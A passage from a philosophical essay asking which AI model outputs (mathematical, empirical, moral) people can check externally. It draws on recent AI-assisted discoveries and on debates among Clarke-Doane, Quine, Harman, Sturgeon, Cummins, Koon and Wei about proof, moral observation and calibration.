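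Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model was initially doubtful that TEMPO would help and included it to investigate how the reaction works. Jastrzębski thinks the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery if fewer experiments had been available. The model's expectations were a poor guide here, and it took an experiment to correct them.

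Molecule.one's AI system, Maria, turned the proposal into instructions for an automated laboratory, which ran 10,080 very small reactions in two rounds. According to the preprint, *TEMPO improves generality and decreases oxidative deboronation*, the variables included the oxidant and its amount, the source of copper, the base, the solvent, the temperature and the starting materials. A photograph in R&D World shows vials with TEMPO beside control vials, which contain no oxidant and give the baseline yield. The laboratory also tried nine other oxidants, which made it possible to tell whether the benefit came from TEMPO in particular or from oxidants in general.

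Human chemists made small corrections to the plan. The largest was to rule out the solvent DMSO, because they feared it would react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. Using DMSO would have meant assuming that it didn't react with them, which is the kind of auxiliary assumption Duhem had in mind. If the stronger oxidants had then done badly, nobody could have told whether they were ineffective or had been used up by the solvent.

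Under the best conditions, TEMPO raised the mean yield from 16.6% to 25.2% and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% from 15.6% to 37.5%. Yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides.

These figures could be misleading because effects seen in tiny reaction volumes can vanish at a larger scale, and when researchers pick the best of many conditions, part of its lead is usually luck. A new test at ordinary scale helps with both problems. Chemists repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of ingredients, and TEMPO increased the yield for 11 of them, more than doubling it for eight. If TEMPO made no difference and each pair's yield was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more increases would occur only about 3% of the time.

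The experiments could also have shown that the model was wrong, and one of its four proposals did fail in the laboratory. But the people who repeated the reaction were part of the project. Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint, which checks the reasoning and the reported data. When OpenAI announced the result in June 2026, it said that reproduction by independent laboratories would be a stronger test and had yet to happen.

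The experiments also did not establish why TEMPO works. The preprint's title credits it with reducing "oxidative deboronation", a breakdown of the boronic acid, but OpenAI still lists the mechanism as needing more work. Jastrzębski found the model's reasoning about mechanisms sometimes unclear or simplistic. A successful experiment does not verify the explanation that came with the prediction, just as a Lean proof does not verify the prose argument printed next to it.

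Someone also has to turn raw measurements into a result. The AI system Robin proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a way to help certain eye cells clear away debris. Robin's analysis of the experiment found a 1.89-fold increase and a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase, according to *Put the lab in the loop*. The choice of analysis changed the size of the effect but not its direction. For weaker effects, it could determine whether any effect is found at all, so comparing the result with chance becomes important. *When AI Does Science* (2025) made this comparison for three radiation biology hypotheses from the AI system Kosmos, using null models, which show how strong a pattern would look if the hypothesis were false.

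### Which empirical claims a check can reach in time

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. The TEMPO reaction is one of the easier cases to check because any laboratory with the ingredients can run it again next week. If people care about the result, a mistake is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. Other empirical claims are just as factual but harder to check.

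Some outcomes take years or a lot of money to observe. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, asked Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents, for drugs that nobody had tried against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose three of its suggestions to test in the laboratory, and one of these, KIRA6, was clearly active. The researchers measured the concentration at which the drug has half its maximum effect on the cells, so a lower number means a more potent drug. It was 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells and 180 in the non-cancerous control cells, so the leukaemia cells were 18 times more sensitive. But in two other leukaemia lines it was 870 and 1,750, so those cells were five to ten times less sensitive than the control cells. If the researchers had tested only the first line, the drug would have looked much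 better than it is.

Even a good result in cells doesn't show that a drug works in patients, and *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the Co-Scientist experiments only as evidence for the hypotheses tested. Binimetinib, another drug Co-Scientist suggested, was active at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in most of the leukaemia lines. Yet an earlier clinical trial had found that, given alone, it did little for patients with a particular mutation whose leukaemia had resisted or returned after heavy treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. By Duhem's reasoning that is legitimate, since the trial may have failed because of the patients it enrolled. But people also defend wrong hypotheses this way. Only another trial could show whether the drug helps newly diagnosed patients, and doctors treating them today can't wait for the result.

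The causes of single past events are even harder to check. A model may state that a certain bank collapsed because of a rumour rather than its bad loans. Nobody can rerun that year without the rumour, so investigators have to rely on traces such as letters, accounts and the fate of similar banks. These traces can rule out an answer. If most customers withdrew their money before the rumour started, the model is wrong. But two explanations may both fit all the surviving evidence, and then there may never be a way to choose between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine was still willing to count history as science, because he held that all knowledge must ultimately be tested against observation. He was less willing to include ethics. On his view, a statement qualifies if it contributes even slightly to a theory that people can test through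 prediction, so a claim can qualify even if nobody ever finds out whether it is true.

Distant forecasts have the opposite problem. If a model predicts that a store for nuclear waste will not leak in its first 300 years, there will eventually be a clear answer, but too late for the people deciding whether to build the store. They could score the model's forecasts for next month and next year, but a good record on those is evidence about the next 300 years only if the same skill carries over, and nobody has a 300-year record to test that. If the model instead predicts a leak and this persuades them not to build, nobody will ever learn whether it was right. A historical claim comes with at least some evidence now, so a distant forecast is usually harder to check for someone who has to act today.

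The doctor, the bank's regulator and the planners of the waste store have factual questions, but none of them can get a decisive check before they have to act. METR's maintainers could reject a patch for poor quality in a single review, even though "poor quality" is an evaluation. So the difference between outputs people can check and outputs they can't isn't the same as the difference between facts and values, at least when the check has to arrive in time to be useful.

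Even when a claim hasn't been checked, people may know what would count as a check. Two oncologists who disagree about how well the cancer drug binimetinib works can agree on a trial that would test it, even if nobody pays for the trial. But a trial alone would not settle whether an insurer owes a patient the drug, just as research on deterrence does not settle whether capital punishment is wrong.

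## Whether moral claims can be proved or observed

Moral claims seem to have no external check, and the usual explanation is that people can prove mathematical claims and observe empirical ones but can do neither with moral ones. Philosophers have argued about both parts of this explanation for decades. Proof establishes less in mathematics than it seems to, and people can, in a sense, see that some acts are wrong.

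### What a proof takes for granted

In 1998, the philosopher James Rachels asked how anyone knows moral facts, given that mathematics has proofs and ethics has no such familiar method. Justin Clarke-Doane (2014) quotes the passage in *Moral Epistemology: The Mathematics Analogy* and replies that it conflates two ideas of proof. A mathematical proof deduces a theorem from axioms, so it shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are. Moral claims can be proved in the same way. Anyone can adopt "breaking a promise is always wrong" as an axiom and prove that it is wrong to break a promise to a kidnapper. The deduction is valid, but it gives people who doubt the axiom no reason to accept the conclusion.

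Rachels could answer that the axioms of mathematics are self-evident and the one about promises isn't, but some mathematical axioms aren't self-evident either. Clarke-Doane's main example is Replacement, a standard axiom of set theory. Under this axiom, if a definable rule assigns an object to each member of a set, those objects also form a set. For example, after the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, set theorists continue counting with infinite numbers called ordinals, starting with ω, ω + 1 and ω + 2. If a rule assigns ω + n to each natural number n, Replacement guarantees that all the ordinals it assigns form a set, from which one can construct the next ordinal, ω + ω.

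Replacement implies that ω + ω exists, which most people who understand the claim believe. But it also has much stranger consequences. Let f(0) be ℵ₀, the size of the set of natural numbers, and let f(n + 1) be the infinite size whose index is f(n). Replacement implies that some ordinal is greater than f(n) for every n. Clarke-Doane does not think such a strong axiom is self-evident in any interesting sense. He thinks it is plausible because it implies things people already find plausible, such as the existence of ω + ω, much as a law of physics becomes plausible by predicting what people observe. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1907 that axioms are often more doubtful than the theorems they imply. If Clarke-Doane's account is right, mathematicians justify their axioms by something like reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements. Many philosophers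 think people justify moral principles in the same way.

People disagree about mathematics as well as morality, which bears on the objection that almost everyone agrees about arithmetic while moral disagreement is common. Clarke-Doane knows of nobody who denies that 7 is prime, apart from philosophers who reject mathematics as a whole, and, with a similar exception, nobody who denies that burning babies for fun is wrong. But people can accept either claim and still disagree about much else. Edward Nelson's arithmetic is consistent with 7 being prime, yet he rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle on which calculus rests, and George Boolos doubted that every set has a set of all its subsets.

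Few people have such doubts, but few people have a serious view about which axioms are true. Clarke-Doane argues that the relevant figure is the proportion of people with a serious view who disagree. If only 100 people understand a claim and half of them reject it, the claim is no more self-evident than one that half of humanity rejects.

This is a good argument against self-evidence, but a proof can be a useful check even if its axioms are open to doubt. One of Lean's three standard axioms is a form of the axiom of choice, which some mathematicians reject. Those who do can check whether a theorem's list of axioms includes choice, and they can still agree with everyone else that the theorem follows from the axioms listed. That is usually enough, since mathematicians, as Clarke-Doane himself observes, are mostly concerned with what follows from the axioms. It isn't enough for someone who wants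 to know whether to keep a promise to a kidnapper, because the answer "you must, if promises always bind" leaves them to decide whether promises always bind.

Clarke-Doane later drew a related distinction in his book *Morality and Mathematics*. As Berry explains in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, he compares moral questions with the parallel postulate, a statement about parallel lines that is true in some systems of geometry and false in others. Once people know this about the postulate, there may be nothing left to settle. But someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five cannot stop after learning that killing is good in one sense of the word and bad in another. In Clarke-Doane's words, "we have to take a stand". Berry objects that taking a stand need not commit anyone to the view that one answer is objectively correct. She may be right, but the person still has to choose,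 and a proof from optional axioms doesn't settle which option to choose.

### Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove a moral principle without relying on disputed moral axioms. According to his Principle of Generic Consistency, every agent (anyone who acts for a purpose) must accept that it has rights to freedom and well-being and that all other agents have the same rights. Gewirth claimed that this follows logically from what it is to act for a purpose, so an agent who denied it would contradict itself. If he was right, a moral principle has the kind of proof that Rachels thought was available only in mathematics.

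Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded the argument in Isabelle, a proof assistant of the same general kind as Lean. In outline it goes:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
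6. So every agent has a right to its own freedom and well-being.

The difficult step is from line 4 to line 5. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right as an obligation on everyone not to interfere, so the proof has to get from what I value to what other people must not do. The annotated code, *Theory GewirthArgument*, does this with three axioms:

- If I necessarily regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
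- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Something is possible exactly when nobody is interfering with it.

Together these imply that nobody ought to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which by definition gives me a right to them.

Isabelle accepted the proof, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, report that a standard laptop can verify all of it in under a second. They also used a program called Nitpick to search for a situation in which every axiom holds. It found one, so the proof does not rest on contradictory axioms, from which anything would follow. That situation contains only one individual, so the axioms are consistent even in a world with nobody else to respect that individual's rights.

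The formalisation also exposed premises that Gewirth had not stated. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply the three axioms between lines 4 and 5, and they describe the problems they fixed as minor. The axioms are small as repairs to a proof, but the first one moves the argument from what an agent values to what ought to happen, and a sceptic can accept every earlier line and still reject it. For example, a burglar needs and values his freedom, but it is far from obvious that he ought to have it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller evidently saw that a lot depended on this axiom, because they looked for the weakest version that made the proof work.

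The third axiom looks false. It implies that whenever something is impossible, somebody is interfering with it. If an incurable illness makes a person's well-being impossible, the axiom implies that somebody is interfering with it, though usually nobody is. Isabelle could not detect this, because the axiom is consistent with the others and the conclusion follows from them. A better definition of interference might avoid the problem, but someone would have to write it and check whether the proof still worked.

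Isabelle certified that Gewirth's conclusion follows from a stated set of axioms and definitions, but it could not certify that the axioms are true or that the formal definition of a right matches what people mean by one. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that their aim was not to defend Gewirth's theory or compare it with others. With suitable axioms, Isabelle would also accept a proof that only the strong have rights. Still, anyone who wants to dispute Gewirth's conclusion can now examine a short list of premises instead of a book.

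### Whether physics supports mathematics

Physics gives another reason to trust mathematical axioms more than moral ones. Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, points out that physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe. If observations are evidence for whatever best explains them, they are indirect evidence for the mathematics too. Philosophers call this the Quine–Putnam indispensability argument, after W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam. Physicists never seem to need moral principles to explain their observations.

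The argument that we should believe in numbers because science needs them has several weaknesses. Hartry Field argues that scientific theories which mention numbers are convenient shorthand for better theories that don't. A function may appear in an explanation of the Moon's orbit, but it has no effect on the Moon. Field finds it "rather like magic" that explaining a physical system should require something that has no influence on that system.

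Scientists also don't seem to test mathematics the way they test the rest of a theory. They demand evidence for a new particle but not for a new function. Clarke-Doane reports Elliott Sober's explanation that experiments support a theory only against its competitors. If all the competing theories use the same arithmetic, the result cannot favour that arithmetic over an alternative. On this view, a physics experiment is a poor external check on arithmetic, because no likely result would lead anyone to reject the arithmetic.

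The argument also covers only part of mathematics. Physics almost certainly does not need the most remote parts of set theory, which Quine himself dismissed as "mathematical recreation", and it probably does not need the axiom of replacement either. If observation were the only support for mathematics, much of what mathematicians prove would be unsupported.

Even where the argument succeeds, it may not answer the question people care about. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, distinguishes justifying beliefs from explaining why they are reliable. The success of physics may justify believing in numbers, but it does not explain how human beliefs came to match the facts about numbers, which have no effects on anyone. Some philosophers think evolution could have given people true moral beliefs only by an astonishing coincidence, and they therefore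 face a similar puzzle about mathematics.

Despite these objections, mathematics and morality still differ. Clarke-Doane doubts that moral claims have any role in the best scientific explanations, whereas mathematics, at least for now, is used throughout them. An engineer who miscalculates a load will make a false prediction about a bridge, and observing the bridge may reveal the error, but someone who reasons correctly from a false moral principle need not make any false prediction. Other people may object, but their objections are evidence of what they think, and they could be mistaken too.

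### Quine's test sentence

Morality looks easier to check than mathematics in one respect, because moral claims are about people and actions, which we can see, unlike numbers. Anyone nearby can see a man kicking a dog, for example. If people can also observe that the kick is wrong, they don't need proofs to check moral claims.

Quine thought moral claims could not be proved or observed, essentially because moral judgements lack an external check. In a 1978 essay, quoted in Alican's *Quine on Ethics* (2021), he called ethics methodologically infirm compared with science. A scientist can test a prediction against the independent course of nature. People can also observe an act, but according to Quine they can judge its morality "only by our moral standards themselves". He concluded that science has some claim to correspond to reality, while ethics has to settle for views that fit together.

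Quine's argument depends on what he called observation sentences. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, explains that all speakers of a language will accept or reject these sentences in the same circumstances because of what they see, hear or feel. Quine's examples include "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit". He thought such sentences make science objective, because theorists who disagree can work out which observation sentences each theory implies and then check whether they are true.

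Quine then tried the sentence "That's outrageous" under favourable conditions, imagining that everyone would agree on sight that it was outrageous to beat a disabled person or to steal a wreath. The sentence still failed his test, because people also apply it to acts they cannot judge on sight. Suppose several people watch a woman cut the lock off a bicycle. Whether they call it outrageous depends on whether they think the bicycle is hers, and some of them may know more about that than others. They do not need such background information to agree that it is raining.

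### White's case for moral feelings

Morton White, once Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought Quine had overlooked a kind of experience that could test moral beliefs. White proposed that a moral feeling can test moral and factual beliefs as a group, much as an experiment tests a hypothesis together with its auxiliary assumptions. His example is an argument about abortion, which in a shortened form goes:

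1. Killing a human being is always wrong.
2. The mother ended the life of a fetus.
3. Every living fetus is a human being.
4. So the mother did something wrong.

Suppose the mother feels that she has done nothing wrong. White compares her to a chemist who expects litmus paper to turn red but sees green. The chemist has to give up something, perhaps an assumption about the chemicals or trust in what the paper seemed to show. The mother can likewise reject the moral principle in line 1, a factual description in line 2 or 3, or, in principle, even the logic. She could also decide that she has stronger reasons to keep the conclusion and dismiss the feeling, just as the chemist may decide that the light was bad.

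White also thought Quine had set the standard for observation too high. Quine admitted sentences can be more or less observational, and he allowed groups of scientists to have observation sentences of their own. A physicist may say "That's green" because an instrument shows a certain wavelength, a judgment that depends on knowledge most people lack. If agreement among most members of a suitable group is enough for physics, White saw no reason to require more in ethics, and by that standard "That's outrageous" can count as an observation sentence.

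This helps with the sentence more than with the feelings. Alican objects that other people cannot inspect a feeling. The chemist can hand the litmus paper to a colleague, but the mother can only report what she feels. Her feeling may also depend on the beliefs it is supposed to test, whereas the chemist's expectations do not affect the colour of the paper. If she never accepted that a fetus is a human being, that may be why she feels no guilt, and then her lack of guilt is hardly independent evidence about line 3. White accepted that moral feelings give no absolute grounds for a moral claim, and his account includes some cultural relativism. A feeling can lead someone to reject a moral belief, as an external check must be able to do, but it is much less independent than an instrument reading.

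Sinclair partly agrees with White. Quine later accepted that all observation sentences depend somewhat on background beliefs, so he could no longer exclude moral sentences for that reason alone. A sentence is observational to the extent that someone can learn to use it just from being in the right situations. Owen Flanagan, another philosopher, had suggested that "cruel" works better than "outrageous" because it is less general. Sinclair suspects that even "That's cruel" takes too much background knowledge and proposes "That's bad" instead. A child can learn a good deal about using it from what is happening and how parents respond, so Sinclair counts it as highly observational. Moral feelings do not qualify, because they depend so heavily on other beliefs, but Sinclair thinks they can still lend some support to a moral view.

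Sinclair's test shows that people can learn to apply a moral word consistently, but not that they apply it to the right things. A child whose parents punish left-handed writing can learn to say "That's bad" whenever someone picks up a pen with the left hand, as easily as the child learns to say "That's a rabbit", and everyone in the household may agree. Agreement about rabbits comes close to settling what counts as a rabbit, since the word means whatever animals its speakers use it for. But the household's agreement that left-handed writing is bad doesn't settle whether anything is bad about it.

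But Sinclair makes a good point against Quine. People can often find out what witnesses don't know. The people watching the woman with the bicycle could ask to see a receipt, and would then probably agree. Many moral disagreements may be like this, and for those a factual check is what people need.

### Harman's burning cat

Harman, unlike Quine, allows that people make moral observations, but his objection is about what those observations are evidence of. He starts with the principle that, given a choice between one death and five, one should always choose the one death. This seems right when a doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others. But the principle also implies that a doctor should cut up a healthy man who is in hospital for routine tests if his organs would save five patients who each need a different one. Almost everyone judges that this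 would be wrong.

The second case counts heavily against the principle, so moral principles can fail tests. But as Harman notes, the test compares a principle with people's feelings about an imagined example. Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also run real experiments.

Harman's next example is closer to a real moral observation. You turn a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it. In Harman's words, "you can see that it is wrong", without having to work it out. He accepts that this is an observation in the sense of an immediate judgement. The judgement depends on concepts and beliefs you already have, but so does seeing that the animal is a cat.

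Harman compares this judgment with that of a physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton". The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton that caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations could explain the thought equally well, it would be no evidence of a proton. But the burning cat and your moral upbringing, he argues, are enough to explain why you think the children are doing wrong. We don't need to add that burning the cat really is wrong, and the explanation would be the same if it weren't.

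Harman considers a possible exception, in which the children burn the cat *because* doing so is wrong, and the wrongness therefore seems to be a cause of what you see. He replies that their belief that it is wrong would explain what they do, whether or not the belief is true.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon disputed Harman's claim with a test that MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out. If a fact is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened even without that fact. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would not have been torturing a cat for fun. They might have been washing it, and you would not have thought they were doing wrong. By this test, the wrongness of the act helps explain your judgement.

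Sturgeon also applies the test to history. He argues that Hitler would never have ordered the murder of Europe's Jews if he had not been morally depraved, and that the movement against slavery would probably have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. If explanations like these are correct, moral facts have effects that people can study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes a common view that having such effects is what makes facts open to empirical investigation.

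Harman could object that Sturgeon has changed too much. To find out whether wrongness itself makes a difference, we should keep everything else the same (the petrol, the cat, its pain and the children's enjoyment) and suppose that none of it was wrong. You would still have judged it wrong.

Sturgeon accepts this but argues that the same is true of physics. Suppose our background beliefs about particles were wildly mistaken, and trails of that kind did not indicate protons. A physicist who held those beliefs would still look at the trail and think "proton". Protons therefore pass the test only if we may assume that our background beliefs are roughly right, and on that assumption moral facts pass too. Sturgeon concludes that Harman has found no special problem for ethics.

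The reply works if the only question is whether someone could be wrong about everything at once, since no check can rule that out. But physicists can test their background beliefs a few at a time. If they suspect that the trail belongs to an electron, they can switch on a magnetic field, which bends the paths of protons and electrons in opposite directions. By contrast, two people watching the cat burn can agree about everything they will see and hear, even if only one of them believes that an animal's suffering matters morally. No further observation of the cat will favour either view. They can appeal to other cases, such as whether it is wrong to burn a baby that cannot yet speak, but their answers to those are also moral judgements.

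The slavery example is harder to dismiss, because the moral fact that slavery was unjust is supposed to have affected the course of history. But there are other explanations. Enslaved people suffered and resisted, and others heard about it and came to believe that slavery was unjust. It was unjust, but we don't seem to need its injustice as a further cause to explain what happened.

Clarke-Doane's 2014 paper gives a reason to be careful about this reasoning. The fact that a place is a restaurant is not needed as a further cause of anything either. People's movements, payments and meals explain whatever it might explain, yet nobody thinks that beliefs about restaurants are unreliable. Harman similarly concedes that we can have evidence for a claim about the average American, even though such a claim never helps to explain anything we observe about a particular American. So the fact that wrongness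 adds nothing to an explanation does not show that wrongness doesn't exist or that nobody can know about it.

But it does not supply a check either. Two people who disagree about whether a building is a restaurant can go in and ask for a menu. Once they know what happens inside, there is normally nothing left to argue about. Defenders of slavery, by contrast, could know how much enslaved people suffered and still deny that slavery was wrong. They were mistaken, but the facts about suffering contradict their denial only if one adds a moral principle.

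Sturgeon's test does have a practical use. He acknowledges that someone who hates children might judge any fun they were having to be wrong. Observers could find out that this person's judgement didn't depend on what the children were doing. They could test a language model in the same way, by changing a scenario from burning the cat to washing it and keeping everything else the same. If the model labels both acts wrong, its answers don't depend on whether the act is cruel. If it labels only the burning wrong, that is evidence that its answers depend on cruelty or something closely associated with it. The experiment can't test whether cruelty is wrong, though hardly anyone doubts that in this case.

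### One piece of advice in six steps

Most moral advice mixes claims people can check with claims they can't. Suppose a warehouse worker tells a model that a colleague signs for brake checks on forklifts without doing them, and that talking to him has made no difference. The model advises the worker to report the colleague. Spelled out, its argument might have six steps.

| Step | Kind | Possible check |
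|---|---|---|
| 1. The colleague signs for checks that he does not do. | Factual | Camera footage or the trucks' logs could confirm or refute this. |
| 2. If he continues, a faulty truck will probably injure someone seriously. | Factual | Accident records give a rough rate, but waiting to see would defeat the purpose. |
| 3. Reporting him will probably prevent this, and nothing milder will. | Factual | Similar cases provide some evidence, but the worker can't try every option from the same starting point. |
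| 4. Reporting him will cost the worker little. | Factual and moral | The worker can estimate the risk of retaliation. Whether that counts as "little" next to an injury is partly a moral judgement. |
| 5. Anyone who can prevent a probable serious injury at little cost, and has no milder way to do it, ought to prevent it. | Purely moral | There is no agreed external check. |
| 6. So the worker ought to report the colleague. | Logical | A proof assistant can check that this follows from steps 1 to 5. |

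Clarke-Doane makes a similar distinction. Evidence bears on whether a particular act has some descriptive feature, such as preventing an injury, but people seem to arrive at principles of the form "if an act has this feature, it is right" by reflection alone. Step 5 is such a principle, and steps 1 to 3 help establish that it applies.

The logic is the easiest part to check. In Lean, step 6 would apply a general rule to one case, as the proof that the blue cat is nice does. Putting the argument into Lean would also make it harder to change a word's meaning between steps. In English, the model could use "serious" for a bruised foot in step 2 and for a lost leg in step 5. A formal version could use a single term in both steps, and someone would then have to decide whether the accident records in step 2 concern injuries of that kind.

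Lean could also detect a missing premise. Suppose the worker had promised the colleague not to tell anyone. As written, step 5 applies regardless of promises, so it is a strong claim that many people would reject. The model could weaken it by adding "unless a more important obligation prevents it". Step 6 would then no longer follow, and Lean would reject the proof until the model added the premise that the promise is not more important than preventing the injury. That premise would be another moral claim with no agreed way to check it.

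The factual checks could overturn the advice without affecting the principle. If the footage shows the colleague testing the brakes every morning, the model has given the worker no reason to report him, but step 5 may still be true. A check that supported the first three steps would not support step 5 either. If the worker then felt that reporting a colleague was a betrayal, White would count the feeling as evidence against something in the argument. The feeling might reveal a real fault in step 5, or it might come from a rule about loyalty that the worker learned at home and never questioned.

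The model could try to prove step 5 from something more basic, such as Gewirth's principle that everyone has a right to well-being. But in Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's version, that right only obliges people not to interfere. The worker is not interfering with anyone by keeping quiet, so the model would need another premise, that people must also prevent harm caused by others. Isabelle could check the longer proof, but the worker would have to judge the new premise instead of step 5.

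## Whether only checkable concepts deserve trust

The warehouse worker still has to decide whether to accept a moral premise that neither Lean nor the camera footage can test. One response is to disregard models' moral outputs and rely on models only for mathematics and facts. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can check a model's mathematical and empirical outputs externally.
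2. People cannot check its moral outputs externally.
3. A learned concept deserves trust only if people can check the outputs that use it.
4. So a model's moral concepts deserve no trust.

The conclusion follows from lines 2 and 3. Line 1 is meant to exempt mathematics and science, but it does so only in part, since nobody can check a 300-year forecast or the cause of one bank's collapse before having to act. Line 2 describes current practice fairly, at least for purely moral claims. Most of the dispute is about line 3, which I will call the checkability rule.

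The rule is too weak if "can check" means only that a check exists. Anyone can check whether 25 is prime, but that gives nobody a reason to trust a model that has learned "odd and not divisible by three" instead of "prime". The rule is more plausible if it requires that the concept has done well when tested on a fair sample of cases with known answers. Testing an instrument this way is called calibration, and the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that philosophical judgements, including moral ones, can't be usefully calibrated.

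### Cummins and Galileo's telescope

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, discusses intuitions, the immediate judgements people make about real or imagined cases, such as the judgement that a doctor may not cut up a healthy man to save five patients. He observes that philosophers adjust their theories to fit such judgements, and sometimes dismiss a judgement to keep a theory, much as scientists do with observations. He thinks the philosophers' method gets whatever authority it has from this resemblance.

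But scientists can calibrate the sources of their observations. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had created them. According to Cummins, the right reply was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape, distance and colour and see what distortions the telescope introduced.

Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* describes what Cummins would require of a similar test for intuitions. The test needs a set of correct answers about the same subject matter. These answers can't come from the intuitions being tested or from any other source that itself needs calibrating, such as experts' intuitions. They also can't be limited to cases on which everyone already agrees, because then the test would be pointless.

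Cummins could think of only one source that might serve as a check on philosophical intuition, a complete theory of the subject that people accept for its simplicity and fertility. But anyone with a complete theory of right and wrong could work out moral answers from it without relying on intuition. Cummins concluded that philosophical intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

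A developer who wanted to calibrate a model's concept "unfair" on 1,000 rejected job applications would have the same problem, because somebody has to label the applications. If staff label them using their own sense of fairness, that sense hasn't been calibrated either. If the developer keeps only the applications on which everyone agrees, the test leaves out the cases where people most want help. A developer who had a complete theory of fairness could program the theory and wouldn't need the model's concept.

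### Concepts with a suspect history

Cummins's argument shows at most that nobody can confirm that moral intuitions are reliable. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, gives a reason to think they are unreliable. Natural selection gave people good eyesight largely because it helps an animal to see where the food and predators are. According to Koon, the moral sense evolved mainly because it helped small groups of hunter-gatherers cooperate. If moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a sense that evolved for cooperation also detected them.

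Koon illustrates this with a story in which explorers from Earth meet aliens who are much like us, except that they refuse to enter huge regions of their planet. An alien ambassador tells the explorers, as if it were obvious, that the regions are forbidden. The explorers find only forest and underground lead, which they work out was once radioactive thorium. The radiation would have altered the aliens' genes, so evolution favoured aliens with an inborn aversion to those places. The thorium has decayed, but the aliens still feel obliged to stay out. Their philosophers argue about whether the aim is to minimise the total time spent in the regions, or whether each alien has a duty to stay out that other duties can outweigh. Koon thinks that once the aliens hear the explorers' explanation, they are no longer justified in believing that the regions are forbidden.

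A faculty with a suspicious history can still be trusted if something else corroborates it. If the aliens had a second, trustworthy way of detecting forbiddenness, and it agreed with their feelings, they could keep relying on those feelings. Koon argues that people have no second way of detecting moral truths, so if moral realism is true, their moral beliefs lose their justification.

This seems to me the best support for the checkability rule, and it applies at least as well to language models. A model gets its moral concepts from people's writing and feedback, so if most people were wrong about how to treat animals, for example, the model would learn the same mistake from both. Its mathematical concepts come from the same text, but people can catch mistakes in mathematics with a proof assistant.

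Still, Koon's argument doesn't fully support the checkability rule, because it combines a missing check with a positive reason for suspicion, whereas the rule treats the missing check as enough. The argument also assumes moral realism. If constructivism is true and moral truths depend on what people would agree to under suitable conditions, it is much less surprising that a sense for cooperation would be good at finding them. Koon hopes that readers will give up realism rather than their moral beliefs. Anyone who uses the argument against models has to defend realism first, and then explain why the argument doesn't also undermine people's own moral beliefs.

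### How a check also trains a concept

Developers can use an outside check to train a model as well as to test whether its concepts are reliable. DeepSeek-AI did this with mathematics problems, and such training may improve the concepts. If it does, the model's mathematical concepts would deserve more trust than its moral ones, even in cases that nobody checks.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turned this into a general claim: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

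- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check corresponds closely to the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

A language model that judges moral answers, like the one Wang and colleagues used, has three of these properties. It is fast, it can score thousands of answers in parallel, and it gives graded scores. But people often disagree about what a good moral answer is, and nobody has shown that the judge's scores correspond to moral quality. So a developer can train a model efficiently on moral answers without knowing what the model is getting better at.

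Wei calls the first property "objective truth" but defines it as agreement. Everyone might agree on a false answer, and a model would learn it as easily as a true one.

The law doesn't divide facts from values. One of Wei's examples of a hard-to-verify task is proposing a diet, such as bison and broccoli, which anyone can do in a second but which would take years to test. The law is also a claim about training, so it doesn't imply that a model can learn nothing where checks are poor. Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that models have solved most benchmarks so far. But he points out that a benchmark without a quick, agreed check would struggle to become popular. We therefore know much less about how models do on tasks that are hard to verify.

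Passing a check can also reveal little about a model's concepts. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem and keeps the ones that score best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. People wanted only a solution to this problem, so it doesn't matter if the arrangement is useless for any other. Confirming that the hexagons fit doesn't show that the model has good judgement about packing them.

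### Open problems and research proposals

Two results from the second half of 2026 seem to support Wei's view. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems solved, or helped people solve, dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis.

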